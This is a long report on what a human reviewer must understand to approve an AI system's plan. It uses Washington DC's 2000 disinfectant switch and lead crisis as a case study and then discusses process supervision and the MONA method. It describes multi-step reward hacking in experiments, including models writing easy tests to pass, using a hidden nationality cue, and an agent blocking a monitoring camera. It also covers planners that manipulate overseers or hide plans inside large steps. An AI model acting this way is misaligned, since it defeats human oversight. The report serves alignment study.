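# What it means for a human reviewer to understand a plan

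## Plans, reviewers and the four things there are to understand

In human review of AI plans, an AI system proposes a course of action, and a person reads the proposal and approves, changes or rejects it before anything happens. The plan might be for building a factory, developing a drug or changing how a city treats its water. Requiring reviewers to understand what they approve seems natural, but the requirement is unclear because there are several different things to understand about a plan, and a reviewer can understand one of them well and the others not at all.

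In this report, a plan is a set of ordered actions aimed at a goal, together with the larger and smaller aims that connect those actions to the goal. The philosophers Yacin Hamami and Rebecca Morris find plans of roughly this kind in mathematical proofs. The planner is the system or person that proposes the plan. The reviewer is the person who must approve, change or reject it before anyone carries it out.

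Eric Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, describes one way to organise all this. He argues against an older picture of advanced AI as a single agent that forms its own goals, makes plans internally that perhaps nobody can read, and then acts. An open agency splits the work into roles. People supply a goal as a prompt. Generative models, which produce varied output on request, draft competing plans, most of which are discarded. Other models criticise and compare the rest. Further systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, under a schedule and a budget, while monitors watch the interim results and guide revisions. One very capable model could fill several of these roles. A follow-up from March 2023, *Role Architectures*, says explicitly that "choice is a human function", with AI systems helping by evaluating and explaining the options.

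The design appeals to anyone who wants to review plans because, if one system drafts a plan and another executes it, the plan has to exist in writing between them, where a person can read it. In a footnote, Drexler says that the systems downstream must be able to interpret a plan description as actions, but only that descriptions, "with caveats", "may also be interpretable by humans". He adds that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection." Instructions that a robot can follow may be unintelligible to a person. One reader, discussing the use of nanotechnology to reverse ageing, pointed out in the comments that such a plan might run to terabytes of machine instructions, which no human could check and which other AI systems would have to check instead.

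Drexler's remark about rejection is advice. Making it a requirement turns it into a legibility rule, under which an AI system may carry out only plans that a human reviewer understands. A reviewer who says "I understand this plan" may mean that they can follow its steps, that they know why the steps should work, that they can foresee what the plan will cause, or that they know why it is better than the other plans on offer. Two people could therefore accept the same legibility rule and still disagree about almost every plan they review.

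### Washington's change of disinfectant

In November 2000, Washington DC's water supplier changed the chemical that keeps the water free of germs on its way to the tap, and reviewers understood some of these four things about the plan but not others. The case is easier to study because no AI system was involved, so nobody has to guess at the inner workings of a machine, and engineers and regulators have examined the decision for years.

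The Cadmus Group's *Review of the Interim Optimal Corrosion Control Treatment for Washington, D.C.* (2007) describes how three bodies share responsibility for the city's water. The Washington Aqueduct, which the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers owns, draws water from the Potomac River, treats it and sells it wholesale. The District of Columbia Water and Sewer Authority (WASA, now DC Water) buys it and pipes it to homes. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) supervises both.

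The plan had few steps. Disinfection has two stages: a first dose kills germs at the plant, and a second leaves a residue that protects the water in the mains. The Aqueduct kept chlorine for the first stage but switched from free chlorine to chloramine, a compound of chlorine and ammonia, for the second. It continued adding lime to keep the water's pH up and so limit pipe corrosion.

Washington switched from chlorine to chloramine to reduce cancer risk. Chlorine reacts with natural material in river water and forms by-products, including trihalomethanes, which are suspected carcinogens. Chloramine is less reactive and forms fewer. Federal rules were also tightening. From January 2002 the yearly average of trihalomethanes had to stay within 80 parts per billion (ppb), and Washington's highest quarterly average in 1999 had been 84. The Washington Times (2004) reported that EPA had mandated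 the switch, and DC Water's *EPA Lead and Copper Monitoring Results* also describes it as necessary for compliance. Judged by its goal, the plan succeeded. By-products fell by an estimated 47% on average, according to EPA's *Changes in Lead Levels during Annual Switch to Free Chlorine*, and by 2006 the highest quarterly average for trihalomethanes was down to 46 ppb.

Then the lead came. American water systems test for lead at the taps of a sample of homes, and they must act if more than a tenth of the samples exceed 15 ppb. The usual summary figure is therefore the 90th percentile, the level that nine samples in ten do not exceed. In Washington, as Washington Aqueduct and CH2M HILL's *Desktop Corrosion Control Study* (2004) records, that figure went from 8 ppb in one monitoring period to 75 in the next, July 2001 to June 2002, when more than half of the samples were over the limit. In a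 letter to the two utilities, EPA (2004) listed the readings that followed: 40 ppb in the first half of 2003, 63 in the second half, and 59 in the first half of 2004. (A later EPA fact sheet dates the first excess a year earlier, to 2000–01. The letter, the study and the Cadmus review all have 2001–02, though The Cadmus Group also reports a suspicion that the 2000–01 samples understated the effect.)

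Those readings came from small samples (53 homes in 2001–02). Wider testing found more than 4,000 homes with lead above 15 ppb and hundreds above 300, according to utility records that *Out of Plumb*, an article on water treatment and lead, cites from the *Washington Post*. Adler (2004) writes in *Lead* that about 18% of some 130,000 homes had lead service pipes, and that lead harms young children's intellectual and physical development.

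It took some years to work out what had happened inside the pipes. In the mid-1990s the Aqueduct had raised its chlorine dose to control bacteria. EPA's *Elevated Lead in D.C. Drinking Water*, a fact sheet from August 2007, explains that the extra chlorine probably turned the crust on the inner wall of the lead pipes into lead dioxide, which hardly dissolves as long as the water remains strongly oxidising. Chloramine oxidises less strongly, so after the switch the crust probably changed back into other lead compounds. These dissolve more readily when the pH is low or unsteady, and Washington's pH had varied between about 7.0 and 8.9. EPA therefore blamed a combination of factors rather than a single event. Measurements from 2004 fit this account. From 2 April to 7 May that year the Aqueduct went back to free chlorine, as it did every year, and WASA sampled seven homes with lead pipes before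 and during the change. At two of them lead was up to ten times lower under chlorine. EPA wrote that experts suspected the chlorine had been controlling corrosion all along, though nobody had added it for that purpose.

The Aqueduct was also familiar with orthophosphate, a corrosion inhibitor that coats the inside of a pipe so that less metal dissolves. In 1994 engineers ran the Aqueduct's water through loops of lead pipe and found that a zinc form of orthophosphate tended to lower lead more than raising the pH did, but with unexplained random spikes. They recommended further study and, for the time being, pH control. In 1996 a consultant to EPA also leaned towards pH control, and worried that phosphate might turn the water red with rust. A 1998 study estimated that the inhibitor would cost $570,000 to install at the two plants and $314,000 a year to run, less $60,000 saved on lime. EPA settled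 on pH control in February 2000. The Aqueduct began adding orthophosphate to one zone of the city on 1 June 2004 and to the whole system on 23 August. According to a 2007 EPA account, lead had stayed under the limit since the first full monitoring period after that.

### Four reviewers

Suppose four reviewers had received the plan in the autumn of 2000, and each had only one of the four kinds of understanding.

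Step-level understanding means knowing, for each action, what the operators do, what they need beforehand and what the action changes directly. A reviewer with this understanding could have checked the ammonia supply and the ratio of chlorine to ammonia. They could also have caught a wrong dose, which matters because badly run chloramination feeds bacteria that make the water more acidic. But they would have had nothing to say about lead, because no step in the plan involved work on a lead pipe. The Aqueduct was a wholesaler and owned neither the pipes under the streets nor the ones running into people's houses.

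The rationale is the explanation of why the steps, taken together, should reach the goal. Here, chloramine's low reactivity would lead to fewer by-products, which would lower the risk of cancer and meet the new limit. A reviewer who understood this could have explained the plan to a city council, and could have objected if someone had proposed a disinfectant that produced just as many by-products. They would then have approved the switch, and they would have been right about everything they understood, because each link held. But the rationale didn't mention lead, because lead had nothing to do with the goal, so the case counts against the view that a sound rationale is enough.

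A reviewer with consequence understanding can say what the plan will cause, including side effects, and how that would change if conditions changed. Such a reviewer would have asked what else the chlorine was doing. EPA's *Microbial and Disinfection Byproduct Rules Simultaneous Compliance Guidance Manual*, published in August 1999, fifteen months before the switch, had already outlined an answer. It told utilities that a new secondary disinfectant may change how strongly the water oxidises, and that such changes affect the corrosion of lead and copper. It advised them to study the effect before going ahead, and suggested lime or a corrosion inhibitor as protection.

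A good reviewer in 2000 could have said "test this on old pipes first", and perhaps not much more. A warning that corrosion rates may change is much less specific than a forecast of 75 ppb. The federal lead rule relied on a theory that assumed a different kind of crust from the one that had probably formed in Washington's pipes. The 1994 tests used loops of new lead, which had no crust, so they could not have shown what would happen to an old one. The reviewer would probably have found precedent reassuring too. When the Aqueduct's team telephoned twelve other utilities after the lead appeared, none reported a direct link between a change to chloramine and lead corrosion. The reviewer also could not have judged whether the plan should go ahead from its consequences alone, because keeping chlorine had consequences too.

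The last kind is contrastive understanding, which is knowing why the planner chose this plan rather than a particular alternative. The reason depends on the alternative. Chloramine was chosen over chlorine because it forms fewer by-products, but that doesn't explain why the planner paired chloramine with lime rather than orthophosphate. A reviewer who could explain only the first choice would have understood half of the decision. One who could explain the second would have known about the spikes, the rust, the cost and the extra phosphate at the sewage works. They might also have noticed that every study behind that choice dated from when the mains carried free chlorine. The case against orthophosphate was therefore based on water that, as it turned out, already contained something protecting the pipes. To see why that mattered, the reviewer would have needed some idea of what chlorine does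 to lead, which is consequence understanding again.

### Understanding, and the feeling of it

Philosophers distinguish knowing that something is so from understanding why it is so. Duncan Pritchard's example is a child whose house has burned down. A parent tells the child that faulty wiring caused the fire, so the child knows the cause but has no idea how wiring could start a fire. A reviewer who had read the 1999 manual and remembered one sentence of it would have been in the same position. They would have known that a change of disinfectant can affect lead, but not whether that matters in a city with no lead pipes or whether a lower pH would make the problem better or worse.

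A person can also understand a whole subject, such as the chemistry of a city's water, which means seeing how a large number of facts bear on one another. Knowing the answer to a single why-question is not enough. Consequence understanding draws heavily on this broader kind, since side effects tend to come from parts of the subject that the plan never mentions.

Understanding comes in degrees, whereas a person either knows or doesn't know that the switch took place in November 2000. In the spring of 2004 the experts had a hypothesis about chlorine and lead. By 2007 they could describe the crusts and rank the contributing causes. They seem to have understood part of the problem at both dates, and more of it by 2007. A legibility rule therefore has to specify both what the reviewer must understand and how well.

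People are also poor judges of whether they understand. The philosopher of science Henk de Regt distinguishes the feeling of understanding, when something seems to fall into place, from understanding itself. On his view, scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an adequate explanation of it that rests on a theory they can use. A good sign that they can use a theory is that they can see roughly what follows from it without doing the full calculation. A person can have either the feeling or this ability without the other.

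In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people can overestimate how well they understand something. They asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks, then to write out, step by step, how some of the devices worked and rate themselves again. The ratings dropped. Rozenblit and Keil named this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. For procedures, such as cooking a dish, and for the plots of films, people's first ratings held up. If that pattern carries over to the review of plans, a reviewer's sense of having followed the steps may deserve more trust than their sense of knowing why the steps will work. It may not carry over, because a machine's plan may be longer and less familiar than a recipe.

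If the legibility rule relies on reviewers to say whether they understand a plan, it tests their feeling of understanding. To test the understanding itself, someone has to ask the reviewer to use it, for instance to explain the plan without the text in front of them or to predict what would happen if the pH fell.

### What review has to catch

How much any of this matters depends on what review is for. A plan can deserve rejection for at least three reasons, and each requires something quite different of the reviewer.

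A plan may contain an honest error, a flaw that the planner did not intend and does not know about. The switch to chloramine is an example. The Aqueduct's general manager told The Washington Times in April 2004 that if chloramine was to blame for the lead, "we didn't know it at the time". There is no reason to doubt him, but the general warning had been in a federal manual since 1999. A reviewer can help with this sort of ignorance simply by being a second person who has read different things.

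A plan may also clash with something that only the reviewer knows, either a fact about local conditions or a judgement about what matters. Washington also provides an example of the factual kind. On 30 April 2004 EPA chose zinc orthophosphate for the first trial of the inhibitor, on the advice of a review panel that included a member with more experience of the zinc form. Arlington County, across the river in Virginia, buys its water from the same plants. It objected that its sewage works might not cope with the added zinc if the treatment was extended to the whole system. EPA had data suggesting that the two forms worked equally well, and on 28 May it changed the plan to orthophosphate without zinc. To raise the objection, Arlington needed to know that the plan would put zinc in the water and to know its own sewage works, but not how phosphate coats a lead pipe.

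The case also involved values, though these are harder to illustrate from a chemistry file. Lead clearly fell when chlorine came back, but EPA said that returning to chlorine for good might trade one public health problem for another, with less lead in the homes with lead pipes but possibly more cancer across the whole service area, including Arlington and Falls Church, where nobody had reported high lead. A planner can estimate both risks, but better estimates won't settle how to weigh a harm that falls on some children against one spread thinly over everybody.

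The remaining failure lies in the planner's aims. An approval-seeking planner has come to produce plans that reviewers accept, whether or not the plans are good. It need not intend to do this. *Role Architectures* compares such systems to domesticated species, because people propagate systems whose results appeal to them, just as they have propagated both useful crops like corn and harmful ones like tobacco. Other planners might have definite goals of their own that nobody gave them. In either case, the planner's reasons (whatever actually led it to choose the plan) may differ from the rationale it offers.

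Nothing in the Washington story resembles this, and the difference affects where a reviewer should look. An honest error could be anywhere, quite possibly in plain view. But if reviewers have shaped a planner by accepting some of its plans and rejecting others, the flaws that survive will tend to be where the reviewers do not check. Drexler's advice to reject poorly explained plans would push such a planner to explain its plans better, but it might not improve the plans themselves.

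## The view that understanding every step is enough

Classical planning, a framework AI researchers have used since about 1970, makes the idea of understanding each step precise. A state is a set of facts that hold at a given moment. An action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before anyone can carry it out, and effects, the facts it adds to or removes from the state. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds after the last action.

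A reviewer can check this by hand. The table below gives a three-step version of Washington's switch to chloramine. At the start, the plant has chlorine, ammonia and lime in stock. The goal is water in which the germs are dead, chloramine is present, by-products form slowly and the pH is high.

| Step | Needs beforehand | Adds | Removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dose the water with chlorine | chlorine in stock | germs dead; free chlorine in the water | nothing |
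| 2. Add ammonia | ammonia in stock; free chlorine in the water | chloramine in the water; by-products forming slowly | free chlorine in the water |
| 3. Add lime | lime in stock | pH high | nothing |

Step 1 needs chlorine, which is available. Afterwards the germs are dead and the water contains free chlorine. Step 2 needs ammonia and free chlorine, and both are present. It turns the free chlorine into chloramine, so the reviewer crosses free chlorine off the list of facts and adds that the water contains chloramine and that by-products form more slowly. Step 3 needs lime, which is in stock, and raises the pH. All four parts of the goal now hold, so the plan is valid. If the planner had put the ammonia first, the reviewer would have found no free chlorine for it to react with and would have sent the plan back.

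But lead is nowhere in the table. Classical planning assumes that an action leaves every fact unchanged unless its list of effects says otherwise, so a harm that nobody wrote down can't make a plan invalid. Step 2 does record the loss of free chlorine, which probably released the lead, but no later step or part of the goal depends on free chlorine. If an engineer had added the starting fact that the crust inside the city's lead pipes is stable, listed it among the things that step 2 removes, and made it part of the goal, the same check would have rejected the plan. The method checks only what the table contains, and the reviewer has to get the contents from somewhere else.

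### The case for checking steps

Defenders of the view can admit all this and reply that people can at least check every step. To check step 40 of a long plan, a reviewer needs its row in the table and the facts that hold at that point, but not the reasoning behind the first 39 steps. Reviewers can also divide the work, with a chemist checking the chemistry and an electrician checking the wiring. The work of checking grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the work of forecasting everything a plan will cause has no such limit.

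Checking steps also puts the burden of proof on the planner. A reviewer who can't tell what a step needs or what it changes simply refuses the plan, and doesn't have to show that the step is dangerous. This matters most with an approval-seeking planner, which might otherwise profit from a confusing passage. And when something goes wrong, the table shows where to look. If the water contains no chloramine after step 2, the fault lies in step 2 or its supplies, and the managers know whom to ask. (They would have had less luck with the lead, since every row of the table came true.)

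*The spectrum* (April 2022), by the AI research organisation Ought, turns this kind of argument into a proposal for building AI systems. Better known by its slogan, "supervise process, not outcomes", it contrasts trusting a system because it has worked well before with trusting it because one can see that its design is right. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work, although nobody had flown one before, because they understood its modules and the plan for unfolding it. Ought wanted people to be able to trust AI systems in this second way, and proposed breaking long tasks into short ones that each make sense alone. For many important tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, the outcomes arrive too late to learn from. Where outcomes are available, Ought expected that capable systems would eventually learn to game whatever measured them.

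Ought also saw why developers might not follow its advice. Developers can almost always raise a system's final score by tuning the whole system on it, but the parts gradually stop doing the separate jobs that made them understandable. In computer vision and language processing, systems tuned as a whole had already replaced the more structured ones.

### Grading steps in mathematics

Researchers could test the idea easily in mathematics, because people can mark a worked solution line by line. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained language models on school arithmetic problems, using either the final answers alone or worked solutions. The two methods produced about equally accurate final answers, with 23.5% wrong after training on answers and 22.3% after training on solutions. But among solutions with the right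 answer, human raters found at least one faulty step in 19.8% of those from the model trained on answers, compared with 11.4% from the model trained on solutions. The raters often disagreed, so these rates are rough. One solution reached the right number of face masks even though it contained the line that a character "goes out 6 face masks every day".

Raters were instructed to count a step as a major mistake if it contained wrong information or if it led to a dead end, so that the solver would have to undo it before reaching the right answer. To judge whether a step leads to a dead end, a rater has to look beyond what the step itself needs and changes and consider the rest of the problem.

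Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) took on harder problems at a much larger scale. The OpenAI team collected about 800,000 human labels on the individual steps of 75,000 solutions and used them to train a model that grades steps. The grader picked one solution from a large pool for each of 500 test problems, and 78.2% of its picks were right. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, while a grader trained on final answers scored 63.8%. Lightman and colleagues attributed the advantage to more precise feedback. Their labellers stopped at the first wrong step, so the grader learned exactly where each solution had failed, whereas a wrong final answer shows only that there was an error somewhere. They called the result a "negative alignment tax" because the safer method also performed better, though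 they didn't know whether this would hold outside mathematics.

A series of steps can all be correct without making progress towards a solution. The labellers rated a step "neutral" if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and "positive" if it also made progress. In an early phase, they extended solutions one step at a time, and some solutions got stuck in endless runs of neutral steps. A reviewer who checked only for correctness would have passed all of those steps.

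Lightman and colleagues scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct, so a hundred steps at 99% each score only 37%. Multiplying makes sense in mathematics because a solution is sound if all its steps are, but it is much less clear that a plan is safe if all its steps are. Uesato and colleagues cautioned about their own results that a bad step seldom helps reach the right answer in mathematics, but that bad behaviour elsewhere can improve the measured result, for instance when an assistant manipulates its users into reporting that they are satisfied.

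The basic argument for grading steps has changed little since then. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) also argues that feedback on steps catches a system that goes wrong halfway but still arrives at the right answer. However, the difficulties have become clearer as researchers have applied the method to agents, which are AI systems that act as well as answer. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), it is often unclear whether an agent's individual action was correct, so developers have to estimate this from the eventual outcome. The graders are usually trained models too, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a system trained directly against such a grader can learn to exploit the grader's quirks without reasoning any better.

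*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* proposes replacing the trained grader with ordinary program code. Each kind of operation has declared inputs and outputs, and the code tests whether each step matches them. This is close to checking preconditions and effects. Both methods can test everything that someone has declared, but they miss everything else.

### Steps that are harmless alone

The main objection to step-level review is that two actions can be harmless separately but harmful together. Suppose harm follows only if facts A and B both hold. One step adds A, a later step adds B, and no harm is listed in either step's row of the table. Lead probably got into Washington's drinking water this way, through the extra chlorine used in the mid-1990s and the replacement of chlorine in 2000.

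A defender can answer that a good reviewer keeps a list of all the facts from step to step, and would notice when A and B were both on it. That is true if somebody has written down that A and B are dangerous together. But a plan involving 100 facts has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three, and nobody will check them all.

An honest planner will only occasionally produce a harmful combination of steps by accident, but training can lead a planner directly to one. In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries actions, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to act in ways that earned a high total reward. Sometimes it earns a high reward in a way its designers would have rejected if they had understood it, which researchers call reward hacking. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use the term multi-step reward hacking for cases that needed at least two steps,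 where no single step would have been enough. Their training method, developed at Google DeepMind, is the most detailed reply to the objection.

To see how it differs from the usual method, number the steps from the present one, so that r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next, and rₙ the reward for the last. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the system to choose the action with the highest expected value of

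r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γⁿrₙ

where γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains it to choose the action with the highest value of

r₀ + A₀

where A₀ is an approval score. An overseer gives this score, without seeing what happens next, for how much the action seems to improve the prospects of the task.

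Under the ordinary method, if an early action makes a later reward easier to get, training strengthens the early action, whether or not anyone understands the connection. MONA stops the later reward from strengthening the earlier action. An action can still earn credit for a future effect, but only one that the overseer could foresee and approved of. A system therefore gains nothing from the first stage of a two-stage cheat, even if the overseer doesn't detect the cheating, unless that stage looks useful for some other reason.

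Grading each step does not provide this protection by itself. If the system still learns from the sum of its step grades and a final reward, it will learn to take steps that earn good grades and also set up the final reward. Farquhar and colleagues gave both training methods the same feedback in their main experiments, so the only difference was whether later rewards could affect the training of earlier steps.

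MONA therefore requires the overseer to do more than follow each step. Someone who knew only the preconditions and effects of adding ammonia could say whether it was possible and what it would do to the water, but could not give it an approval score, because that requires a view of what the step is for and whether it will help. The best defence of step-by-step oversight thus relies partly on knowledge of the rationale and the consequences, which means giving up the claim that step-level understanding is enough.

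Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method also still gives the system an incentive to make the overseer believe that an action is useful. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, which discusses an earlier version of the idea, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects that the explanations attached to each step would grow more elaborate, then manipulative, and finally false where the auditors could not check them. He still thinks this is much less bad than training a system to seek power in the world, and agrees that the method solves the narrow problem it was meant for.

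### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues built three small test environments, each designed so that cheating would take more than one step.

In the test-writing experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) received a programming problem in plain English and wrote ten test cases, each pairing an input with an expected output. Another model graded these for correctness but ignored how much of the problem they covered. The first model then wrote a program, and most of its reward for this step came from the share of its own tests that the program passed. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct tests that were very easy to pass, and then poor programs that passed them. It earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on a better set of tests that the researchers had kept back. The model trained with MONA earned less reward and wrote better programs.

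This result is a problem for anyone who wants to review steps one at a time, because the tests were correct and the program passed them, but the fault lay in how the two fitted together. However, the model had already trained so much on similar problems that it had little left to learn, so the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions. They think this affected the training in subtle ways.

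In the loan experiment, the same kind of model read an invented loan application, wrote a summary that was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the applicant from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the data, the correct decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time, so the model could score higher by using nationality. After ordinary training, the decisions depended on nationality although the summary never mentioned it. The researchers confirmed this by changing only the nationality on each application, which made the model's score fall sharply. With MONA, the same change made no difference, and the model scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

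The blocked-camera experiment took place on a simulated four-by-four grid. The agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for every step it took. A camera pointed at the hole ended the episode once it registered a box going in, so the designers expected the agent to deliver one box. But the agent could also push a box in front of the camera and then score twice. A second box made up for the penalty of a hundred steps, and an episode lasted at most fifty, so the extra steps were always worth taking. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced an agent that blocked the camera, while MONA did not. In the version that used a neural network, according to the released data, the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and did what the designers wanted in 7.7%. For MONA the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

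In the camera world, the researchers also tested a worse overseer by adding random error to approval scores based on perfect foresight. With more error, the fully short-sighted agent completed the task less reliably. Counting rewards from the next few steps as well made up for some of this, and even with a lot of error the researchers found settings at which the agent did the task without cheating. If rewards from too many steps ahead counted, the agent cheated again.

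Two of these environments have only two steps, and the third fits on sixteen squares. They show that the mechanism works as the theory predicts, but not how often large AI systems would find such tricks in ordinary work.

### When the overseer looks at results

More information about what a step leads to does not always improve an overseer's judgment. Farquhar and colleagues tested the effect of such information in the loan task. A separate model, which did not change during training, made the loan decision from each summary, and the summary's approval score depended on how well that decision scored. The decisions soon depended on nationality again, even though the training was as short-sighted as before.

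The approval score had come to measure what the summary achieved rather than whether it seemed sensible to someone thinking about it. Any trick that improved the result therefore improved the score, even if no one had noticed it. A prediction market could cause the same problem. Traders who had spotted a trick might correctly bet that a step would succeed, and the overseer would see only the price.

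Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing the approval score by how much they depend on results. The safest is for overseers to ask whether the action would help if they had to finish the task themselves, but this excludes any plan they could not carry out. In a looser version, which the researchers used in their main experiments and expect to suit many cases, overseers judge how useful the action will be if the AI system carries on from there. In the version that depends most on results, overseers let the whole plan run in the real world and reward the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

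This makes estimating an agent's step grades from eventual outcomes look worse than it did in the earlier discussion of mathematics. It may produce more accurate grades, but it also again lets a system learn tricks that its overseers don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues rule out several automatic methods of this sort for that reason.

### What the restriction costs

A system that is rewarded only for what its overseer can foresee will miss good ideas that the overseer can't. The standard example is Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that such a move would be "difficult, if not impossible" for a system trained with MONA to learn.

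They add that Go is unusual because its rules define winning perfectly, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. Where the reward only roughly matches what people want, a baffling plan that scores well may be brilliant or may exploit the mismatch, and people often can't tell which. In 2025 the researchers advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time, and to rely on better monitoring first. They meant MONA for much more capable systems, or for cases where even rare hidden failures would be intolerable.

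The restriction's effect on performance depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA loses no performance if the approval scores reflect perfect foresight. If the scores correctly measure how well an expert would do from each point onwards, the trained system does at least as well as the expert. Real overseers will fall short of both conditions.

Byrnes thinks auditing every step would take a great deal of work for systems powerful enough to matter. He imagines an AI system that is designing an aeroplane and proposes emailing the bolt supplier to ask at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. This may be an excellent idea, but an auditor who hasn't worked on the design can't tell. Finding the email reasonable is not enough, because the system's only goal is to pass the audit. The auditor has to pick out this email from thousands of similar proposals as the one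 that moves the project forward. In the worst case, the auditor would have to redo much of the project to judge a single step.

A small follow-up from March 2026 points the same way, though only weakly. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, returned to the blocked camera and replaced the perfect approval scores with scores from simple trained classifiers, which is closer to what a developer would have in practice. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, where the original experiments used about a million, and ran most settings only once. As he points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. Longer training might improve its work or bring the cheating back. (The 91.5% and 0% cheating rates for the original agents come from data that the DeepMind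 team released, and Heath did not run those experiments again.)

### What counts as one step

The argument so far depends on the reviewer knowing where one step ends and the next begins. For Farquhar and colleagues, a step ends when the system receives a reward or some response from its surroundings. One turn of a conversation is a step, and so is one request to a website. MONA does not prevent cheating within a step. In the test-writing experiment, for example, the model could have written a program that recognised its own test inputs and returned the expected outputs without solving the problem.

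They advise choosing steps safely smaller than the smallest one in which the system could do unacceptable harm, and no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. This might allow quite long steps for a weak system, but they say the steps might have to be very short for a system far more capable than people, and they don't know how short.

A coarse step can hide a plan. Byrnes describes a system that thinks for five hours, while nobody can see its thoughts, and then proposes to send one email. In the version of the idea he examines, all of this counts as a single step if the system had no contact with the outside world while thinking. A reviewer could know exactly who will receive the email and what it says, and so understand the step perfectly, without knowing that the email is the start of a plan that was never written down.

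Classical planning allows the same thing. A planner can merge any valid sequence of actions into one large action, listing only what the sequence needs at the start and what has changed by the end. Suppose an agent in the camera world blocked the camera, put two boxes in the hole and then removed the obstruction. The merged action would be described as "put two boxes in the hole". Because the camera is clear both before and after, the reviewer would approve an accurate description that omits the blocking, which is the only thing wrong with the action.

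Dividing the plan into smaller steps doesn't solve the problem either. The agent in the camera world moved one square at a time, about as small as steps can get, and no single move was objectionable. To catch the trick, a reviewer would have had to treat "block the camera" as one unit, larger than a move and smaller than the whole episode. They could only have chosen that unit if they already knew why the camera was there and what the agent stood to gain by blocking it. A list of what each move requires and changes doesn't include either of those facts.

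## The view that the reviewer must grasp why the plan should work

A reviewer had to know the purpose of both the camera and the agent's moves to see what was wrong with blocking the camera. Mathematicians have discussed this kind of knowledge for over a century, because they regularly meet proofs they can check line by line without understanding.

Henri Poincaré wrote in 1908 that some people think they understand a proof once they have checked each inference, but that most also want to know why the inferences come in this order rather than another. As long as the steps seem "engendered by caprice", they don't believe they have understood. Bourbaki, the pen name of a group of mostly French mathematicians, similarly argued in 1950 that a reader who has only verified the deductions one by one still lacks the ideas that led someone to this chain of deductions.

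Applied to plans, this means a reviewer should approve a plan only if they grasp its rationale. They must be able to say what each step is for and why steps like these should reach the goal.

### A proof as a tree of aims

Hamami and Morris, in *Understanding in Mathematics*, make the idea precise using the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning, in which a plan usually grows out of a single intention. Someone who intends to build a house has to turn that intention into narrower ones, such as digging the foundations and connecting the water, until they reach things they can simply do. Bratman calls the thinking that leads from an intention to narrower ones practical reasoning.

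A proof has the same structure. The author begins with the intention to show that the theorem is true, and breaks it into smaller things to show. At the ends of the branches are single inferences, which the author can draw without further planning. The written proof reports these inferences in order and often leaves the reader to work out the tree. Hamami and Morris use a proof that n² + 3n is always even. Slightly simplified, its tree looks like this:

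- Show that n² + 3n is even for every whole number n
  - Show it for even n
    - Infer that n = 2k for some whole number k
    - Infer that n² + 3n = (2k)² + 3(2k)
    - Infer that this equals 2(2k² + 3k), which is even
  - Show it for odd n
    - Infer that n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k
    - Infer that n² + 3n = (2k + 1)² + 3(2k + 1)
    - Infer that this equals 2(2k² + 5k + 2), which is even
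  - Infer that it holds for every n, since every whole number is even or odd

On their account, a reader understands the proof if they can rationally reconstruct this plan, which involves tracking and rationality. Tracking means rebuilding the tree from the text. The reader has to notice that the author split the problem in two, see which lines belong to which half, and see that the last line joins them. Rationality means reproducing the practical reasoning at every branching, so that the reader could get from the larger aim to the smaller ones on their own. Here the main decision was to treat even and odd numbers separately, which is a standard way to prove something about all whole numbers. A reader who had never seen this method could track the whole proof without knowing how anyone thought of it.

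People don't make the decisions in a plan in the order they carry them out. For example, someone planning a trip chooses the bus to the airport near the end of planning, though taking it is one of the first steps of the trip. In the same way, the last inference in the proof that a plan works corresponds to the first planning decision. A reviewer who reads a plan from the first action to the last therefore doesn't see the decisions in the order they were made.

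The tree also helps a reader who only partly understands a proof to point to the gap. They may have missed part of the structure, or may see the structure but not the reasoning behind one of the branchings. Hamami and Morris suggest measuring how well someone understands a proof by the share of the tree they have reconstructed, perhaps giving more weight to the difficult parts. A reviewer could similarly report, "I follow everything except why you need the second warehouse", which is more useful to a manager than a general feeling of having understood.

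Hamami and Morris test the account on a short proof that James McKay published in 1959, which is easy to check but hard to understand. It concerns groups, which are collections of elements with a rule for multiplying any two of them. In each group, one element, written 1, leaves the others unchanged, and every element has a partner with which it multiplies to 1. The theorem is that if a prime number p divides the number of elements in a finite group, then the number of elements x for which xᵖ = 1 is a multiple of p. McKay begins with all the lists of p elements that multiply to 1, and counts these lists in two ways. A reader can verify each line easily and still wonder where the lists came from.

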